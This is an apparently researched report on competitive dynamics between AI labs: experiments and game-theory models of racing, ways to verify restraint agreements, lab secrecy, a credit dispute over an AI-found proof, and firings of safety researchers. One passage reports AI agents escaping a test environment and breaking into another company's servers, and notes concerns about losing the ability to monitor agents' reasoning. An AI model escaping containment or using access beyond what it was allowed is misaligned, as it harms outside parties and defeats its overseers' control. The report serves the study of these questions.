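When simulated players strongly tend to copy more successful ones, the model predicts that they will choose Unsafe 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk. Real players chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The model comes closer to these figures when one another's success has little influence on the simulated players and they often switch strategies at random. None of the four strategies takes account of who is ahead, so the model can explain copying but can't directly show how falling behind affects risk-taking.

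### Other contests

Every player in this experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether people take more risks in a race than they would alone. Tournament experiments, in which people earn a prize for beating others, come closer to testing this because they vary the competition.

*No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) describes tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive one, fewer than 10% of players followed that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risks as the game went on. Players took fewer risks when they faced fewer contestants or no longer saw what the winners had done. *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) likewise found that people took more risk when a smaller share of contestants could win.

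In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (2024), people gathered less evidence before acting when they could see both their rivals' strategies and results, but only if their pay depended on doing better than others. Labs gather evidence in a similar way when they test a model before release, so this gives some support to the worry that publishing capabilities makes a close race more dangerous.

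The evidence on whether people take more risks when they fall behind is mixed. In *Risk-Taking Tournaments* (2008), Nieken and Sliwka studied contests between two people who each chose a safe or a risky strategy. They predicted that risk-taking would depend on the size of the lead and on how far the two gambles succeed or fail together, and the players mostly behaved as predicted. A leader can protect the lead by copying the trailer's gamble if the two gambles always succeed or fail together, but not if they are independent.

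People who fall behind may also give up. Aghion and colleagues (2014) ran experiments in which players paid for research that could move their technology up a step. Stronger competition increased investment by players who were level but reduced it among those who were behind, especially when little time was left.

Leaders can be reckless too. HuffPost (2011) describes a study of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants bet some of their winnings on a final question. Of the leaders who already had enough money to be almost sure of advancing to the next stage, 43% placed a bet, which could only reduce their chances. Leaders took such excessive risks much more often than the contestants behind them.

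People who fall behind therefore seem to take more risks mainly when a gamble could plausibly close the gap. This fits the race models, in which a close rival is more dangerous than a distant one. A lab a few weeks behind would have more to gain from skipping a test than a lab two years behind, which might do better to sell a different product.

### When the danger is shared

In the AI race experiment, a setback hurts only the player who suffers it, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when their risks fall on others, which is the main worry about AI. If everyone shared the danger and players counted only their own share, as labs do in Gan's model, they would take more risks. But they might instead take fewer, because many people dislike harming others.

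The players were not AI developers either. Their average age was 28, the prize was worth £2, and the session took about 20 minutes. The chief executive of an AI lab has more to lose, but also has advisers, a board and perhaps years to watch what a rival does.

Some newer experiments include a shared disaster. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), groups of about five people each get ten tokens a round and decide how many to spend on preventing a flood. If the group spends fewer than six tokens per player, there is an 80% chance that everyone loses the tokens they kept. Each player would prefer the others to do the spending. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) gives AI agents a similar problem, with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of disaster if they miss their target. Neither game has a prize for coming first, so they don't test whether players will keep spending on protection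 while a rival pulls ahead.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) studied an arms race in which two players buy weapons and the one with more can pay to destroy nearly all of the other's ability to earn. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Trade that benefited both players made an attack less likely but did not necessarily stop the players from buying weapons. Rivals may therefore keep racing even when they have good reasons not to fight.

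AI models are a poor substitute for human players in these games. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the two-player AI race, and the average share of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People averaged 56% and differed much more from one another than copies of any one model did. When tested, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could recall the rules 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Models that choose Safe may therefore be responding more to the word "Safe" than to the payoffs.

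### Playing at being a lab

Role-playing exercises are less controlled than experiments but more realistic. In Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has run and refined since 2019, people use cards and dice to play government leaders and technology executives as AI grows more powerful. The game's developers report that the companies usually end up racing each other, with firms "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally", according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

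An executive in the role-play can promise one thing and do another. The Safe and Unsafe buttons in the online experiment can't capture this kind of behaviour, because each player sees exactly what the rival did. Role-plays are good for finding moves that a formal model leaves out, and for letting officials feel the pressure of a decision before they face a real one.

Role-playing games about AI labs are weak evidence of how often real labs would race or cooperate. A game's developers choose the rules and rewards and also describe the results. Players bring their own ideas of how an AI executive behaves, perhaps from news stories about an AI race. If a race develops in most games, the cause could therefore be the incentives, the players' expectations, or both. To separate these, the organisers would have to run the same game many times with different rewards, or with players told a different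 story about the industry.

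## Under what conditions can rivals keep an agreement not to race?

No court can force a country to keep a promise to slow down, and labs may have only informal assurances from one another. Such an agreement therefore lasts only while each side expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. That expectation depends mainly on how long the rivalry will last and whether one side could end the rivalry by cheating.

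### The price of cheating

Two labs that play the prisoner's dilemma only once will both race. Suppose instead that they play it repeatedly with the same payoffs, and each promises to be careful until the other races, then to race forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

A lab that cheats gains 1 in that round, because it gets 4 instead of 3. In every later round it loses 1, because it gets 2 instead of 3. Let *δ* be the probability that there will be another round. The expected number of later rounds is then *δ*/(1 − *δ*), and keeping the agreement pays if

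*c* − *a* < (*a* − *d*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

where *a* is a lab's payoff when both are careful, *c* its payoff when it races alone, and *d* its payoff when both race. If *δ* is 0.9, the labs can expect nine more rounds, so cheating gains 1 and costs 9. If *δ* is 0.4, they can expect only two thirds of a round, and cheating pays. A lab that cares little about future profits behaves as if *δ* were lower.

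*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. With *δ* at 0.9, a lab that makes the promise expects 30 in total if its rival makes it too, and 18 if its rival always races (0 in the first round and 2 in each later one). A lab that always races expects 22 if its rival makes the promise and 20 if its rival always races too. Making the promise is therefore better if the chance that the rival will do the same is more than one in five.

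This assumes that the victim can retaliate. Suppose a lab that cheats might win outright before its rival can react, and that winning is worth 50. Keeping the agreement is still worth 30. Cheating brings 4 at once, followed by 50 if the lab wins and an expected 18 if it doesn't, so it pays if the chance of winning outright is above 25%. If a single success is certain to decide the race, the cheater has no later loss to fear, and the labs face the same incentives as in the one-off game. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress in AI could have this effect.

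Labs can misread each other, and under a grim trigger, one false alarm would end cooperation for good. Some forgiveness avoids this, but it also reduces the penalty for cheating.

### Five things that make restraint easier

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that help rivals cooperate. Four are the payoffs in the two-by-two table, and the fifth is trust.

| Factor | Meaning | Example in AI |
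|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each lab thinks the other will probably be careful | Labs admit outside visitors and explain why they released a model or held it back |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | Customers pay more for systems they can rely on |
| Low exposure | A lab loses little if it alone is careful | Chip suppliers give careful labs early access to new processors, so they lose less ground |
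| Low advantage | A lab gains little by racing against a careful rival | Courts make a lab pay for the harm done by a system it released too soon |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both race | An accident brings heavy regulation on the whole industry |

Improving one factor can reduce how much of another is needed. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better to race however much it trusts its rival. But suppose courts took 1.5 from a lab that raced alone, cutting its payoff from 4 to 2.5. A lab would then do better to be careful if it thought its rival was more than 80% likely to be careful too. If a lab that was careful alone also got 1 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to about 67%.

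Trust can grow or collapse quickly, because a lab that sees its rival's trust in it fall has reason to trust the rival less. Askell and colleagues therefore suggest that labs open up to one another in small steps, so that neither has much to gain by cheating at any one step. They also point out that a lab may break an agreement without meaning to, either because it doesn't foresee what will happen if it spends too little on safety or because the agreement is unclear about how much is enough.

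### Trading knowledge for restraint

A lab or country that is behind has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it there. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes that the leader share older discoveries if the other side stops its own research towards transformative AI, a breakthrough so important that it decides the race. The leader passes on an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, they go back to racing.

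The laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first and doesn't share it. Both also face fewer accidents, because only the leader is experimenting.

Whether rivals can agree depends on how far apart they are. In one example from Stafford and Trager's paper, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader feels secure enough not to share its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research, and when a lot depends on who wins. High stakes help because they make the leader more afraid of a race. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing from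 4 to 1 per period, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

A large enough gap between the two sides prevents a race, unless ordinary advances are worth so much that both sides race however large the gap is. Sometimes the gap prevents a race without any deal, because a laggard with almost no chance of winning gives up.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge with it works. The leader keeps moving ahead while it pays, so the laggard's threat to start racing again weakens, and eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it is too late. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

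The model for this exchange is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps them use the technology and checks that they are not building bombs. The first American and Soviet drafts banned only the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade, and the superpowers added the promise of civilian help. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though in the early 1960s President Kennedy expected the number to grow vastly within a decade.

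It is hard to say how much of this is due to the exchange, since many countries were also under an ally's nuclear protection. Some studies have found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The danger of helping the wrong kind of research may be greater in AI, where ordinary and dangerous advances often use the same methods. The laggard also has to accept that it will eventually lose the race. A small country might accept this in return for better technology, but it is harder to imagine a great power doing so.

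### Slowing down together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms that care only about profit could slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1, and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any moment when either firm's capability is ahead of safety, but not otherwise. Firms that are pacing move at speed *g*, level with safety.

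A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* for each unit of capability it adds, and shrink at a lower rate *β* for each unit its rival adds. As the danger rises, pacing first becomes possible, and then racing can no longer last. In the simplest version, the danger is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are, and disasters strike at a rate *λ*. The two cutoffs are then:

- *λ* = (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), below which both firms prefer racing together to pacing together.
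- *λ* = (1 − *g*)*α*, above which a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival races.

The cutoffs differ because a firm that slows down alone gives up the full growth *α*, while firms that slow down together also spare each other the damage *β*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to *g* = 0.75, they would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a disaster rate of 0.6 would rule out a permanent race. Faster safety research can therefore make firms more willing to wait for it.

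Between the two cutoffs, firms can keep to pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks away. A firm that slows down alone may not lose much, but even a small loss is a reason not to go first. In one example, the firm ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing.

The agreement is also demanding for a firm that is ahead, which must hold back until its rival catches up before the two pace together. If capabilities are already far beyond what is safe, the leader may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of danger and lost growth. Firms that want to pace are therefore better off agreeing early.

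An agreement is also harder to keep because outsiders may not learn how capable a model is until the company releases it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, *L*, between a firm's internal progress and the moment when its rival can see it. A firm that races in secret gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards. When the danger is between the two cutoffs, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, raising the disaster rate from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples the longest delay the agreement can survive. Delay has a similar effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With *δ* at 0.9, cheating is worth the collapse that follows only if it stays secret for at least seven rounds.

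Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release. One way is to admit an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access to the lab similar to an employee's. Such a commitment won't help if the danger is so low that both firms would rather race, and it isn't necessary if the danger is high enough.

### A pause out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's interest even if the states choose only once and can't punish each other later. In their model, two states each decide whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state faster, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both. *C* is the ratio of the harm from losing control to the benefit of winning safely.

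Take two equally capable states that gain nothing if the other wins. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. With the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82%. The paper's formulas then give these thresholds:

| Value of losing safely, if winning safely is worth 1 | Both can keep a pause if *C* is above | Each pauses even if the other races if *C* is above |
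|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The agreement can fail if one state is well ahead of the other. Suppose *C* is 2, a value at which two equal states could keep a pause, but one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both pause. The weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, so it races. The stronger state still prefers to pause. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". An exchange of knowledge like Stafford and Trager's might give the weaker state a reason to stop racing.

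The 15% figure is an assumption based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. The model also makes pausing unusually attractive, because a pause carries no risk and a state that pauses can still win. That is closer to slow and perfectly safe development than to a ban, during which nobody would get the prize, so the thresholds may not apply to a real moratorium.

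The paper cites public statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, though it accepts that the prospects for a moratorium currently look limited. Such concern is only weak evidence of what a government would give up to avoid the danger.

### Pledges with penalties

A developer that doesn't want to slow down alone can make a conditional commitment, a promise of restraint that binds it only if its rivals make the same promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such promises among firms that tend to copy whichever strategy is most successful. Before two firms compete, each can pledge to work safely. If both pledge and one cheats, the other can slow the cheater down, but loses some of its own speed by doing so. Nobody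 punishes a firm that refuses to pledge, but then its rival doesn't have to work safely either.

In the main example, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. When the risk of a setback is below 33%, the firms are better off as a group if they take the risk. Above 78%, they tend to choose safety anyway. Pledges help between these levels, where the firms would do better to be safe but tend not to be. Over much of this range, firms that pledge, keep their word and punish cheats do best. But if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some firms make the pledge and break it. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

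Han and colleagues would rather punish only firms that break a pledge than punish all unsafe work, which in their model also discourages risks worth taking. Their argument depends on a setback hurting only the firm that took the risk. If a catastrophe would hurt everyone, firms that refused to pledge could be as dangerous as those that broke their pledge.

Outside penalties also seem to matter in practice. Askell and colleagues compare two US industry schemes, one for nuclear power and one for chemicals. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can punish companies.

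### What inspectors would have to see

Rivals can punish a breach only if they find out about it, but inspections don't always have to be very reliable. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with *δ* at 0.9, a player gains 1 from a round of cheating and loses 9 if caught, so a detection chance above one in nine per round is enough to deter cheating. Inspections would have to be much more reliable if a single undetected breach could win the race.

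An agreement on AI might limit how much computing power each side has, what it trains, or how it uses its models internally. Computing power is the easiest of these to check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider how inspectors could monitor known chips, track new ones and find hidden ones. They expect inspectors could reliably monitor known chips, if necessary by switching them off. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and another, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print them.

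Hidden chips are the weak point of an agreement not to race. A data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, needs about 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In a test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Public records link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain untraced after a closer search. They could not rule out a hidden data centre with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s if a country tried hard to conceal it.

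Inspectors could check a lab's declared training runs by rerunning part of the work and seeing whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that goes in and out of a computing cluster. This would provide evidence of how a lab used its chips but would not reveal undeclared chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes controls built into the hardware as possible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

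Internal use is harder to check from outside. A lab could obey a limit on training and still use a finished model to speed up its own research. Counting the lab's chips would not reveal this, so inspectors would probably need access to its staff and records.

Progress in software is even harder to detect. A better training method may be only a few lines of code, and it can reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model. Suppose better software halves this requirement every year. A project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need 12,500 in three years and 6,250 in four, when satellites might miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that any limit on computing power would have to fall over time, and that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of the system to fail. Spreading training across many small sites would also make the search harder.

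Stafford and Trager are less worried about secret research, because large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that others could probably see. In one version of their model, the exchange of knowledge sometimes survives even though the leader can't observe the laggard's research, because secret research costs money and an accident could reveal it. These deterrents work best when the decisive breakthrough is far off. If it is close, a small hidden project may be worth the risk, and by then better software may also have made the project easier to hide.

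## What do labs and researchers publish, and what do they keep from rivals?

AI labs used to learn a lot about one another by reading papers. Most leading labs now keep the details of their best models secret and limit what staff can tell outsiders. This makes it harder to judge how far ahead a rival is or whether it is keeping a promise.

### From open papers to embargoes

In the 2010s, companies let their researchers publish partly because many of the people they wanted to hire came from universities, where careers depend on publications. When OpenAI started in 2015, its founders promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage staff to publish. In 2017, researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design OpenAI used for its GPT models and the basis of most language models today. As late as 2022, DeepMind produced 12% of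 the world's most-cited AI papers, according to Sifted.

OpenAI broke with this custom in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a version less than a tenth its size. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages while outside partners studied the risks. In August, two graduate students built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing power. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the model therefore kept others from having one like it for a few months at most, and the model turned out not to be very dangerous.

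By March 2023, OpenAI had products to protect. It sold access to GPT-4, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. With GPT-2, OpenAI had explained how it built the model but withheld the model itself.

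In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing.

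Mathematicians have noticed similar delays. In 2024 DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof model had solved three difficult competition problems, but it took more than a year for the methods to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, Scientific American reports. Peer review is slow, so secrecy probably explains only part of the delay.

### What labs disclose now

The best available measure is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on 100 kinds of information they could make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in December 2025. Some of the fall is due to stricter criteria, but companies also became less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

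Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and design. IBM scored 95 overall, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights but scored only 32 and 26. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed much more than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

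Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low bar because each company can choose its own plan as long as it is honest about it. Outsiders can still check a company's conduct against its published plan. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and the dispute is over what OpenAI's plan requires.

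The public knows more about how labs intend to handle danger than about how they build their models. For example, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the number of messages its AI agents exchanged while solving a famous problem (2.7 million), but not the model's size or how OpenAI trained it.

### Why keep it secret?

A lab may keep information secret to protect its profits, to stop criminals from misusing it, or to keep it from a hostile state. Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but each reason suggests a different kind of secrecy:

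| Reason for secrecy | Who must not see the information | Who still could | When the lab could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | Competitors | Evaluators and regulators who promise confidentiality | When competitors have caught up |
| Misuse | Anyone who might use it to do harm | Vetted researchers, including those at rival labs | When defences are ready |
| National security | Foreign governments and companies | The lab's own government and trusted domestic rivals | When hostile states could no longer gain from it |

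DeepMind's reported six-month embargo looks mostly commercial. A fixed delay makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of rivals, but dangerous instructions would still be dangerous after six months. A short delay might give OpenAI time to fix a weakness in its models, but that wouldn't explain holding back papers in which Google's own models did badly.

GPT-4's size is also more useful to a competitor estimating costs than to a criminal. Misuse is a more believable reason for secrecy about GPT-2, because OpenAI wasn't yet selling access to its language models, although some critics suspected it wanted publicity. A lab's explanation is more convincing when the lab gives something up by acting on it. For example, delaying a profitable product because of a danger is better evidence of concern than delaying only the paper.

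These tests don't work for model weights, which are valuable to competitors, criminals and foreign spies, so any lab has all three reasons to guard them. SB 53 makes the reasons a little easier to examine. A company may remove trade secrets or security-sensitive details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

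### How open should labs be?

Published research lets outsiders check a lab's claims and build on its work. Safety researchers at universities can look for flaws only in systems they can study, and labs waste effort when each has to discover the same mistake separately. The head of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation* (2025) that the restrictions would slow progress in AI. Startups benefit from free research, though, and people who think AI is moving too fast may welcome slower progress.

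Openness can also do lasting harm, since a lab can't take back a paper or a set of weights. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe compare AI with computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps because the software's maker can fix it. Society's vulnerability to convincing fake text is much harder to fix, so publishing a way to produce such text may help attackers more than defenders.

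Nick Bostrom raises a different objection in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If everyone can copy the leader, rivals stay close together, and the leader has less room to slow down for safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled this kind of close race. Gan's model suggests the opposite, because if labs shared every discovery immediately, speed would no longer win the prize. The difference depends largely on how completely labs share. Labs that publish most of their methods but keep the last few improvements secret could stay close together and still have a reason to race.

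Labs could confidentially show outside evaluators what they don't want to publish. This reveals less to competitors, but the public then has to trust the evaluators.

### Credit and the Navier–Stokes dispute

Competition for credit gives researchers a reason to publish finished work quickly and to keep quiet about unfinished work. AI strengthens both incentives, because a company with enough computing power may now be able to finish in days what others have worked on for years.

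The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether their solutions can "blow up", or reach infinite speeds, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer. In 2026 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working towards an answer in a personal collaboration. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. On August 15 they found that the Euler equations, a simpler version without friction, can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They announced this on September 7. The next day, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations themselves can blow up under a smooth outside force.

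OpenAI writes that it heard a rumour on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. It set a new internal model to work on all the unsolved ones, with separate groups of agents trying to prove and to disprove that Navier–Stokes solutions always stay smooth. About 100 agents first found a blowup in the Euler equations without outside force. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 finished the proof on September 5. The company says it contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge afterwards to offer a joint announcement recognising their priority, and that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work.

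Buckmaster found the use of an outside force suspicious because hardly anyone else was taking that approach, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. He had been putting drafts into Codex, and says he asked twice whether OpenAI had trained the model on them and got no answer. He also says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Buckmaster recalls that when he said he might go public, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

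Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data, and has called for an independent investigation. OpenAI says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. But it says their Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, Smithsonian Magazine reports. If that is right, the August breakthrough did not reach the model through training, though earlier drafts might have. OpenAI also points out that its Euler result differs from the pair's.

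Nobody disputes that a rumour started OpenAI's effort. Hearing that a problem was within reach may have been enough, even if no details leaked. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may now have an incentive towards "no longer sharing any promising research directions". The dispute had already affected how people published. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he and Alpöge had felt pressured to release before they could make it readable.

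Both teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid for the underlying method, according to Quanta Magazine. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story. Publishing their ideas helped others solve the problem sooner, but it also let better-equipped teams reach the famous result before they did.

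On September 11, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They object more to haste than to secrecy, writing that companies rush to announce solutions without taking time to explain the new ideas or cite earlier work. The medallists value famous problems mainly because solving one used to be a sign of better understanding, but a company that uses these problems to test its models can solve them without providing that understanding. More than 7,000 people signed within a week.

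Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians can work together to interpret an AI proof, as they already do with very long human ones. This answers the worry about understanding better than the worry about credit. A good explanation of the AI's proof won't make up for the years of work that young mathematicians may lose, a risk Tao describes in Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*.

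### What staff may tell outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in.

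Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He says that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety groups, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

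OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a blog post that sides with the researchers. OpenAI said the misconduct went further, but did not explain how. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and still plans to bring in outside evaluators.

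The public evidence doesn't show whether the researchers broke the rules. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details of confidential material, but it could still share them with the three people it fired or with an independent reviewer. Balesni has invited the company to send the researchers its concerns in writing. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong will probably tell evaluators less. Written rules on what employees may share would help. So would giving embedded evaluators direct access to records, so they rely less on what individual employees dare to tell them.

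In 2024 OpenAI reportedly fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document about safety and security, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comments. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he gave up his shares in OpenAI so that he could criticise it. After a public outcry, OpenAI released most former employees from their promises not to disparage the company.

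### Knowledge that moves with people

Researchers who change jobs can't legally take confidential files, but they remember which experiments worked and which didn't. Zeki Data, a company that tracks 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten AI companies, found that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June, Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini's development, moved to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper moved to Anthropic. Zeki's figures, which Nolan reports, come from public information and may miss some people. They don't show what knowledge people took with them or whether their new employers used it.

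Safety knowledge also moves between labs when researchers change jobs. John Schulman, who led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, left for Anthropic in August 2024. The following February he joined Thinking Machines, a startup that also hired OpenAI's former head of safety, Lilian Weng, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

Companies can slow the spread of ideas by restricting when staff may join rivals. DeepMind has made some departing staff in Britain wait up to a year before joining a competitor, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). By then, much of what they know may be out of date. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this had helped Silicon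 Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because ideas spread faster when people could change jobs freely.

Strict publication rules may also encourage people to leave. DeepMind began losing more staff around the time it tightened its rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules made the lab less attractive to scientists. Current and former employees also mention competitors' pay and shares, low morale and the growing focus on products, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed. If they did contribute, departing staff may have brought competitors some of the knowledge DeepMind wanted to protect. University researchers and regulators can't match the labs' salaries to hire these people, so they would have to wait for the papers.

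## How do rival labs work together on safety, and does the law allow it?

Rival labs hide their training methods from one another but still cooperate on safety. They exchange warnings, two of them have tested each other's models, and three are planning a body to set common standards. Antitrust law partly limits how far they can cooperate, because it forbids competitors from making agreements that reduce competition, such as agreements on prices or output. Labs can usually share safety findings lawfully, but an agreement to slow down development may break the law.

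### Warnings and cross-tests

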